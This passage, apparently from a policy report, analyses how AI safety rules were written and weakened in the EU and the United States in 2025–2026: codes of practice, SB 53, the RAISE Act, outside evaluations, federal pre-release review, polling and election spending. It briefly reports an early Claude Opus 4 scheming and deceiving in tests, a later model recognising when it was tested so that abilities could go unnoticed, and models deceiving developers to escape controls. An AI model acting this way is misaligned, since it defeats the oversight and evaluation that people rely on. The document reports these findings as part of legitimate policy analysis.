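On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Two months later, the procedural rules for investigations and fines were still a draft (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Under the draft, the Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart the clock, up to a limit of ten years. Companies would be able to see the evidence against them only through outside advisers.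 It is too early to judge from enforcement how much the code's vaguer phrases require.

Others have begun to interpret those phrases. The signatories have formed a taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help them apply the code consistently. In October 2026 the European Commission published a legal analysis of the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for risk. It compares the commitment with good practice in other safety-critical industries and adds a detailed checklist for allocating responsibility. Such a checklist can turn a vague duty into one that an inspector can verify. Every signatory has a reason to follow this stage, but hardly any of the thousand people who helped with the code are likely to do so.

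### The missing energy figures

The code and the AI Act sometimes differ on details. The Act requires providers to document how much energy their models use, or to estimate it if they don't know. On the code's form for this information, a provider that lacks critical data from its computing supplier and can't make an estimate may instead state which data it lacks.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the European Ombudsman that this exemption violates the Act and makes the duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). He had first gone to the Commission, which replied that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate. If that is right, the Commission can approve a code with a clause that contradicts the law, as long as the rest of the code is good enough.

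The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*, 2026). She asked the Commission to explain why it could not assess individual parts of the code (European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). In April the Commission began consulting developers for a study of AI's energy use that could also lead to an energy label (MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption*, 2026). Anjinho closed the inquiry on 8 October, encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

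The exemption suits developers, but that doesn't prove they asked for it. A small company that rents its computers may have no way of knowing how much electricity those computers use. The case shows how much can depend on one politician who reads the form closely, since few voters would notice a blank box in a document that companies don't have to publish. But the Ombudsman can't order the Commission to change anything. The AI Office can encourage an update to the code, but each company would then decide whether to sign it.

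## Company frameworks and government testing in the United States

Under the EU's code of practice, companies set their own risk levels, but independent experts chose the risks and wrote the duties. American lawmakers have left more to the companies. California has required the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027, but both states let each company decide what its framework requires.

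### From promise to legal duty

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Under all three, the company would better protect a model against theft and misuse if it could, for example, seriously help someone make a biological weapon. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments to publish such frameworks.

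No regulator had to approve these documents, and the companies could rewrite them. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. One argument for such a clause is that one careful company can't prevent a danger that another has already created. But the clause also gives the least careful developer some influence over everyone else's standard.

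Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), and most risk management was still voluntary. State legislators built on these commitments. According to a California State Senate press release, SB 53, which became law, "codifies these voluntary commitments". Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state assembly, told the privacy association IAPP that his bill held companies to "even less than what they promised".

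### Three texts compared

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required more of developers. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a developer would have had to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties and other "critical harms", and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, after 165 companies and organisations had registered their opposition, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53 the next year.

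New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators rewrite it, and they replaced nearly all of it in March 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the danger thresholds | The company, under a legal duty of reasonable care and with state guidance | The company | The company |
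| Ban on releasing unsafe models | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No; the company describes how it uses outside assessors | Same as SB 53 |
| What the company publishes | Safety protocol and audit report, with redactions | Framework and summaries of test results, with redactions | Same, but the framework must go into "detail" |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
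| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The penalties differ more than the table shows. For a model trained with $500 million of computing, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a second, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

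SB 1047 did not set the number of attempts in a hacking test either. The developer would still have written its own testing procedure, but a court could have decided whether that procedure showed reasonable care, partly by comparing it with those of similar developers. If every developer ran ten attempts, a company that also ran ten could have argued that this was normal practice. Company documents would therefore have influenced the legal standard even under the strictest of the three texts.

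Under the bill, a state agency would also have issued yearly guidance on preventing unreasonable risks and binding rules for auditors, both subject to approval by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The bill reserved one seat for the AI industry and none for consumers or workers, and it barred members from having a financial interest in any company the board regulated.

### Following one's own framework

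Under SB 53, a framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company defines its danger thresholds, how it reduces risks and how it protects unreleased models from theft (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)). The law doesn't say where a threshold should be or how to test for it. Legislative staff acknowledged this in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), which says developers must describe "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company could apparently comply with the clause on outside assessors by saying it doesn't use any.

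A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue (Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). The law therefore gives companies a reason to make their promises vague. Suppose one developer promises a hundred attempts in its hacking test and runs eighty, while another promises "appropriate testing" and runs ten. The first has broken its framework and the second probably hasn't, although the first tested its model much more thoroughly.

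The fine may also be too small to deter a company that has made a precise promise. If a promised round of tests costs $10 million, skipping it saves ten times the maximum fine for one violation. Bad publicity could cost the company more than the fine, but only if someone outside the company finds out that it skipped the tests.

Several clauses in SB 53 make that more likely. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Employees who assess these risks are protected from retaliation if they report violations. For each new model, the company must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders were involved. The summary can leave out the number of attempts, as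 it can under the EU code, and the company may remove trade secrets from what it publishes. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see the full safety protocol on request, but SB 53 gives the state no power to review what a company has removed, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

Each company must also describe in its framework how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A document that ISO or an industry group publishes next year could therefore influence what developers promise without legislators reviewing it, though each company decides how much of it to adopt.

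### The case for company authorship

The decision to leave the technical content to companies had support outside industry. The Secure AI Project, one of three advocacy groups that sponsored SB 53, defended it in a letter reproduced in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The group wrote that the bill "simply requires companies to be transparent about the approaches they are using", rather than prescribing technical standards. Thomas Woodside, who works there, called such requirements "evidence-generating policy", because nobody yet knows what the main harms will be and published frameworks can help lawmakers write better rules later.

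Unlike a legislature, developers also know which tools and prompts bring out a model's abilities, and their engineers have usually spent months with it before anyone else sees it. Developers can revise a test within weeks, whereas the European standard EN 18286 took almost three and a half years. Models would probably have mastered a test chosen at the start of that process long before it ended.

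These are good reasons for companies to design tests, but weaker reasons for each company to decide alone what counts as a pass. A regulator could leave the tasks to the developer and still require it to publish the number of attempts, the success rate and the tools the model had. Such a rule would go out of date slowly, because any test of this kind involves some number of attempts. Companies can write their own frameworks quickly, which also makes it easy for them to weaken those frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Changing conditions may justify such a decision, but the public had no say in it.

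California's legislators didn't apply the argument about outdated rules consistently, because they removed a power that would have helped SB 53 keep up with the technology. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of which developers it covers. The final version fixes the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations in training, with stricter duties for developers that also have $500 million in yearly revenue. The state's technology department can only recommend changes to the definition.

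### How SB 53 and RAISE became weaker

The Assembly committee's staff wrote that legislators had narrowed SB 53 by September 2025 "to address opposition concerns". The staff reported that the bill's maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million, its revenue threshold had risen from $100 million to $500 million, and it no longer protected contractors as whistleblowers or required yearly outside audits.

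This record is better evidence of industry influence than anything available about JTC 21 because it includes the reason for the changes as well as their direction. The listed opponents were mostly business associations, such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce. But the record doesn't show which group asked for each change. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. When the outlet asked who had made individual edits, the office said it could not answer. A second San Francisco Public Press investigation (2026) reported that the legislature later refused to release the relevant correspondence.

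The dropped audit requirement came from the governor's own experts, a working group Newsom convened after the veto that recommended outside assessments. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, explains that the audits would have started only in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Auditors would have checked whether a company followed its own safety protocol. The public lost a way to catch violations of those protocols, but the audits would not have made a weak protocol stricter.

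Industry was divided. Anthropic provided technical assistance on the bill and, as KQED (2025) reported, was the first large AI company to endorse it. The company also spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill, according to the San Francisco Public Press. We can't infer from this spending whether Anthropic wanted a stricter law or a weaker one, because a supporter may lobby for either.

One threshold in the bill became stricter. Until September, the bill defined a catastrophe as an event that killed or seriously injured more than 100 people. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee, asked Wiener at a hearing where that figure had come from and said it seemed like a lot. The final law uses 50. Her question may not have caused the change, but any voter could understand this technical threshold.

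A less visible edit in California narrowed when companies must report the theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief can train the safeguards out of a stolen model. The July draft required companies to report a theft if it could lead to safety risks, but the final text requires a report only if the theft causes death or injury. A report before then might help the authorities stop the thief. The office of Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored New York's bill in the state senate, said the original version had deliberately closed this gap.

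Then Hochul sent New York's legislators a new text. People who had seen it told Axios that it crossed out the RAISE Act and replaced it with wording taken almost verbatim from SB 53 (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like RAISE (Bloomberg Government, *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying*, 2025). Gounardes said the governor's office had insisted on California's approach. Supporters had sent 73 of the 79 letters that legislators received about the original bill, so here too, the number of letters didn't decide the outcome.

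Hochul gave a different reason in her signing memorandum, objecting that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Her replacement text, however, leaves the specifics to the companies. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that the original bill also required developers to keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. The new text omits that requirement.

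Uniformity is a better defence of New York's alignment with California. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group that had lobbied against the New York bill, welcomed the alignment because it gave companies clearer expectations across states. Furniture makers wanted a single flammability test for the same reason. But New York could also have achieved uniformity by persuading California to adopt the stricter text, which companies seeking a single rule would seldom request.

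Legislators recovered some of what they had lost. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that they restored the 72-hour deadline, which now also applies when a company reasonably believes that an incident has happened. They also required a framework to explain how the company "handles" risks instead of how it "approaches" them. They didn't restore the release ban, and the narrower rule on stolen weights stayed.

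This fits the prediction that public attention affects headline duties more than details. A 72-hour deadline makes a good press release, and hardly anyone will notice that the clock doesn't start when a thief copies the weights and nobody is hurt. (The San Francisco Public Press goes too far in describing the reports as limited to incidents that have already done harm. Companies must also report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk.)

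New York's most important gain may prove to be a new office in its Department of Financial Services. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, authorises the office to make rules and consider additional reporting and publication requirements, and it requires developers to pay the office's costs. The office could probably make companies publish how many attempts they ran. It is less clear that it could set a minimum number, because the law requires each company to describe its own thresholds. If the office hires people who understand evaluations, it gives New York the kind of standing expert body that the public needs according to the theory.

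### Who writes shared testing practice

AI companies work together on testing methods through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta later joined. Its members fund it, and it publishes reports on how to assess dangerous capabilities and reduce risks. Olson expected small groups with a large stake, like this one, to organise easily. The Forum's reports are obvious candidates for "industry-consensus best practices" under the state laws. A consumer group can read them after publication but has no vote on their content.

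The American government's counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and helps write guidance. NIST has published drafts for public comment, including one on the misuse of advanced models, so anyone can at least read them and object before they are final.

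Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before release. Taxpayers fund it, but it has no legal power to demand a model. It also influences practice by giving away Inspect, a program that other testers use to build and run evaluations. METR, a non-profit organisation in California, has had a similar influence through its measure of how long a task an AI model can complete. These groups can improve a test without joining a committee, because developers and other evaluators can adopt their methods, but they can't make a company treat a bad result as a fail.

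### Access on the company's terms

METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits. It still needs a company's permission to test each new model before release.

METR had about three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 model before its release in April 2025. METR warned that it had done the work quickly and with simple supporting software, so the model might be capable of more than the tests showed. For GPT-5, released that August, METR had four weeks and could also read the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about how it had trained the model. In exchange, METR accepted confidentiality terms and agreed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication, a condition METR disclosed in the report. There is no sign that OpenAI changed a finding,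 but readers have to trust both organisations on that point.

Companies sometimes publish unwelcome results. Apollo Research, a British evaluator, advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often in tests. In May 2025, Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card (a developer's description of a model and its test results) and released a version it had trained further.

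Time was a bigger problem with Claude Opus 4.6. According to the model's system card, Apollo received early versions in late January 2026, less than two weeks before the release. Because the model so often remarked that it was being tested, Apollo didn't expect to learn much without designing new experiments. These would have taken too long, so Apollo gave no formal assessment. Bengio and colleagues describe a general problem in which models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

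Anthropic reported Apollo's decision openly, but the state laws would have let it say much less. They require a company to summarise the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but not to say how many days the evaluators had, what information the company withheld or whether it could edit their report. Disclosing these facts would help readers judge an evaluation without helping an attacker.

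### The federal turn of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, was unusually good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump, who had promised to keep the government out of the industry's way, signed Executive Order 14409. According to *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026), the order directed national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and a framework for developers to voluntarily submit unreleased models. The government could have access for up to 30 days before release, while an earlier draft had reportedly set the limit at 90.

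The order also ruled out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. But ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version. Anthropic had to withdraw both models, which became available again on 1 July.

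On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

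The left-leaning Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, in its *What Should Be Done* (2026), both argued that a supposedly voluntary programme had become compulsory approval. In October, the legal publication Lawfare published *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which called the result a licensing system in practice.

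The administration finished the testing framework in early August but declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to ask for details. In November The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release any (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

Some evidence suggests that industry influenced the order. Developers had good reason to want a voluntary system, an explicit promise of no licensing and a shorter review, and the text of the order includes all three. Nobody has shown that developers caused these choices, and an administration opposed to regulation might have made them anyway.

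The events that followed look more like state influence. Stigler expected industries to acquire regulation for their own benefit, but Anthropic lost its two best models for almost three weeks. A rival could have gained from that, but there is no evidence that one asked for it, and OpenAI faced its own restriction two weeks later. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) describes the order as part of the administration's habit of governing by broad executive discretion. Officials and Anthropic had been in dispute since February over the military's use of its models, so the controls may have been partly a punishment. The Center for American Progress accepts that they may equally have been a legitimate response to a dangerous model.

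Outsiders can't tell whose influence prevailed on the technical details. Officials may have written the benchmark themselves or relied on company engineers, who know the models best. They may have asked for a hundred attempts or ten. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture can't be applied, because it requires comparing a policy with the public interest and this policy is secret. Public alarm about AI hacking may have helped persuade the government to act, but voters can't press for a stricter pass mark if they don't know the current one.

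Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Publishing the hacking tasks could help criminals and let developers train their models to pass them. These risks don't justify hiding who makes the decision, how long it may take, what evidence a company can offer or how it can appeal. When GPT-5.6 went on general release, users could learn that officials had approved it, but not which tests, if any, it had passed.

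## Surveys, campaigns and elections: what the public asks for and what it gets

In many polls, large majorities of Americans say AI models should be tested before release, although the size of the majority depends on the alternatives the poll offers.

### Support for testing

Gallup and SCSP, a think tank that works on technology and national security, surveyed Americans in the spring of 2025 and reported majorities for government regulation and for testing by independent experts. According to Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals* (2026), 80% of respondents wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development.

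Three polls covered testing more directly. They are Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and a survey of Republican voters by Americans for Responsible Innovation, reported in The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026). Verasight is a survey company, while the other two are advocacy groups that favour AI regulation.

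| Poll | People asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, June | 1,690 adults | 89% for making companies publish safety-test results; 89% for independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment; 80% for federal power to block a risky system |
| AI Policy Institute, June | 1,007 likely voters | 78% for mandatory standards, 8% for no regulation; 66% for standards, 21% for a ban on more powerful systems |
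| The Hill, May | Republican voters | 71% for mandatory testing, 17% for voluntary testing, 12% for release without testing |

Verasight's respondents could support or oppose each rule, and the questions about publication and review were easy to support because they mentioned no drawbacks. The AI Policy Institute presented the case against regulation before asking people to choose, and most still chose regulation. Its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) adds that voters preferred required to voluntary review by nearly three to one, and that having Congress override state AI laws was the least popular idea. The polls covered different groups, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but support for compulsory testing clearly reflects more than a tendency to agree with pollsters.

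American law gives people part of what they ask for. The California and New York laws make companies publish summaries of their test results, but neither requires an outside review before release or lets officials block a model. To block two of Anthropic's models, the federal government had to use export controls, which Congress hadn't written for this purpose.

### How high AI ranks

Americans are increasingly uneasy about AI. In June 2026, 52% told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly (Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026)).

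Very few people choose a candidate mainly because of AI. Shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections, a New York Times/Siena poll asked voters an open-ended question about which issue mattered most to their vote. Fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres, which tied for 19th place, while 22% named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% picked AI as the country's most important problem. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that even these small numbers put AI ahead of crime among battleground voters in one poll and ahead of education in the other.

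In the exit poll, by contrast, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #85*), though more cited government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. A reader could conclude that AI was a dominant issue from the exit poll alone, or that it hardly mattered from the Siena poll alone. The two results can both be right, because a voter can have several major factors but only one most important issue.

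A small group of committed voters can still decide a close race, because the margin moves by two points if 1% of voters switch from one candidate to the other. Brad Carson, who leads a network of political committees that favour AI safety rules, makes this argument, and the politics of gun control has worked this way for years. But those voters would have to know which candidate wanted the stricter test, and candidates rarely campaign on that.

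### Rival polls on SB 1047

Polling on California's SB 1047, the AI safety bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, shows how much wording can change the results. In July 2024, the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) described the bill as requiring safety tests and making developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they hadn't taken appropriate precautions. It mentioned supporters' fears of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and opponents' worry that such laws would hurt small and open-source developers most. In that survey, 59% of respondents supported the bill and 20% opposed it.

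The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted a different poll in August. Its respondents read that some people thought burdensome regulations like SB 1047 could drive companies, investment and jobs out of the state. After reading this, 28% supported the bill, 46% opposed it and 26% were neutral. Net support was +39 points in the first poll and −18 in the second, a 57-point difference that is too large to be sampling error.

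The AI Policy Institute then wrote a questionnaire with Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher who was sceptical of regulating AI. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that more than six in ten voters supported the bill, about 2.5 times as many as opposed it. This is probably the best of the SB 1047 polls, because each side could object to wording that favoured the other. Its result is close to that of the institute's earlier poll, which suggests that the Chamber's poll was more slanted than the institute's earlier one.

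These polls differed in their samples and dates as well as their wording, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the wording. A survey experiment could, by randomly dividing one sample and giving each part a different version of the question. Researchers could ask half the sample whether a developer should run a hacking test a hundred times instead of ten, and ask the other half the same question but add that the extra runs would delay the model by two weeks and raise the monthly subscription by a dollar. The difference between the two halves would show how much support depends on the delay and the price. By varying both across several groups, researchers could estimate roughly what people would give up for a stricter test. The AI Policy Institute's forced-choice questions come close to this, but they compare whole policies and don't measure what people would give up for any particular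 test.

### What a drafting committee can learn from a poll

Eighty-nine percent of Americans support independent review before deployment, but a standards committee that wants to follow them still has to decide who chooses and pays the reviewer, how long the review lasts and whether the reviewer can read the model's reasoning. Many of Verasight's respondents would probably have accepted METR's hurried test of o3 as an independent review.

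A pollster could ask about those details, but most respondents would first hear of them in the question and have little else to base an answer on. The AI Policy Institute tried something similar in 2024, when Anthropic proposed changes to SB 1047. It reported that Californians supported the bill as written by 65% to 25% and disagreed with Anthropic's changes. The finding on the bill is fairly reliable because several polls have found similar support. The finding on the changes depends much more on how the pollster summarised amendments that few respondents could have read.

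Polls are more useful when a technical choice rests on a value judgement. People don't need to understand evaluations to say whether a law should count an accident that kills 50 people as a catastrophe, or whether they would accept a later release in return for lower risk. A committee could turn such answers into a risk threshold, and engineers could then work out how many attempts a test needs to detect that level of risk.

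Polls are harder to use for deciding who should write the rules. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to use it responsibly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). The largest group in Verasight's poll, 43%, doubted regulations drafted by industry. This distrust may explain why independent experts are so popular. The answers also shift with politics, while a standards body has to choose an arrangement that will outlast several governments. Democrats have become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI (Pew Research Center, *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 2026), probably because a Republican is president.

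### A ban and a delay in the same law

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI offers a rare comparison, because the same legislators changed both a highly visible rule and several obscure ones. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 as part of a programme to boost competitiveness (European Commission, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*). Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Both had formally approved it by the end of June (Shumaker, *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

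| Change | Who is known to have wanted it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| New ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent | European Parliament | A new prohibition |
| Duties for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | European Commission, which proposed the Omnibus | The rules remain but start later |
| AI in machinery taken out of the Act's direct scope | Germany's chancellor, Siemens and ASML | Machinery law applies instead |

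The ban is the kind of change that salience should produce. In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, had filled the social network X with sexualised images of real people. Any voter could understand the harm and the remedy. In a European Parliament statement, Michael McNamara, one of its two negotiators, called the ban "a key part of the Parliament's mandate". But salience may not fully explain the ban, because makers of "nudifier" apps are unlikely to have much of a lobby in Brussels and few respectable companies would want to defend them. A ban that affects established industries so little might have passed with less public anger.

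The law's details may prove harder. Its ban on selling systems intended for making such images is simple enough, but it also forbids companies to sell a system without "reasonable safety measures" against making them, which could affect any general image generator. If a tester asks for a forbidden image in 1,000 different ways and succeeds twice, someone will have to decide whether the company's measures were reasonable, and few members of the public are likely to be following the issue by then.

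The official reason for the postponement was that the standards weren't ready, which was true. Without the Omnibus, duties for most high-risk systems would have begun on 2 August 2026, more than two months before the Official Journal cited the first AI Act standard. Companies would have had to work out for themselves what the law required, and small firms would have struggled most. The Commission could have written common specifications instead, but it had no plans to do so. Companies gained at least 16 months without the duties, whether or not they had lobbied for the delay. Several JTC 21 experts suspected that some companies had also slowed the committee's work. If so, those companies benefited from their own obstruction, but nobody has proved that they did this.

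There is more evidence of lobbying on machinery. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) reports that the exemption followed pressure from Chancellor Friedrich Merz, the engineering company Siemens and ASML, which makes the machines that print computer chips. Under the new arrangement, AI in machinery has to meet only machinery safety rules, not the AI Act as well. Parliament says safeguards will keep protection at the same level. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Commission can add requirements for high-risk AI to machinery law by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. How strict the rules for AI in machinery turn out to be therefore depends on a technical text the Commission has yet to write, and Siemens has much more reason to follow that work than a factory worker does.

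Avoiding two sets of rules for the same machine is a reasonable aim, and the exemption may do no harm. Still, the public got a new ban, while the less visible changes gave companies more time or fewer duties. A smaller change went the other way, also on an issue voters notice, fake images. The Commission had wanted to delay the duty to watermark AI-generated content until February 2027, but the legislators brought the date forward to December 2026.

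### Money in the 2026 midterms

American AI companies and their critics spent heavily on the midterms through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest industry network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the biggest donors. On the other side, Public First wants stronger safeguards.

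*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that groups wanting stricter rules spent $44.4 million and the industry's side $27.9 million, whereas Olson's theory predicts that the industry would outspend everybody else. This happened because the industry was divided. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm, so a large part of the safety side's money came from an AI developer. Anthropic may sincerely want stricter rules, and it may also expect to cope with them better than its rivals. Some money also came from outside the companies, since a smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, drew on teachers' unions as well as people who work in AI.

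The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores's defeat therefore did not gain the industry an ally. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in Congress in November with Public First's support.

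Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered in the general election, according to Gage. It won mostly in safe seats. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that similar spending by the cryptocurrency industry on candidates who are going to win anyway rewards loyal politicians and makes a committee look powerful. Such spending could still help a company when legislators discuss the details of a bill, because a new member may remember who helped. Culpepper's research suggests that expertise and access matter more than donations at that stage.

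The safety groups' results don't prove that their money worked either. Public First supported candidates in both parties. Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, which suggests that party mattered much more than AI. Another group, Tomorrow Together, opposed six candidates and all six lost, but they were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the effect of the Democratic wave.

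### Did AI move votes?

Analysts disagree about whether opposition to AI affected the 2026 midterms. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger over data centres helped shape key races. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it was published had records favourable to AI. That figure means little without a comparison to the Republicans who survived in similar districts. If about the same share of them had such records, it would not show that supporting AI lost anyone a seat.

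By contrast, Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so the subject no longer set them apart. Exit polls partly support this, since most Republicans also opposed having a data centre nearby but still voted for their party (CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026)).

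The law firm WilmerHale and the newsletter Transformer differ mainly in emphasis on how much AI mattered in the 2026 midterms. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) says that many factors drove the results but that AI "stood out as a newly prominent issue". Hashim (2026), in Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks that AI didn't decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. The poll rankings favour Hashim's view. WilmerHale also has a business reason to stress the subject's growing importance, because it advises companies that face government investigations.

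The local ballot measures are much easier to interpret, because views on AI don't have to be separated from views on the economy or the president. Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41, mostly by supporting bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning. But they worried mainly about electricity prices and what would be built near their homes. Someone who votes to block a data centre in Ohio has expressed no opinion on how its owner should test a model for hacking ability. Some campaigns raised the larger dangers, and one advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

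The election has not yet led Congress to change any safety rule. Hashim expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 that sets tough safety standards and requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved, although President Trump would have to sign it. Such a law would establish a rule, and probably a stricter one, but an agency or a standards body would still have to write the tests.

Hearings could affect details more directly. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to use subpoenas and to ask how companies test their models before release. It also expects questions about the capacity and independence of the government's AI testing centre, which has changed its name a second time, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A committee could use a subpoena to find out how many attempts a developer made, which the state laws let the developer leave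 out.

But the same attention gives companies another reason to keep their safety frameworks vague. WilmerHale advises its clients to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress and state attorneys general.

### Children's safety

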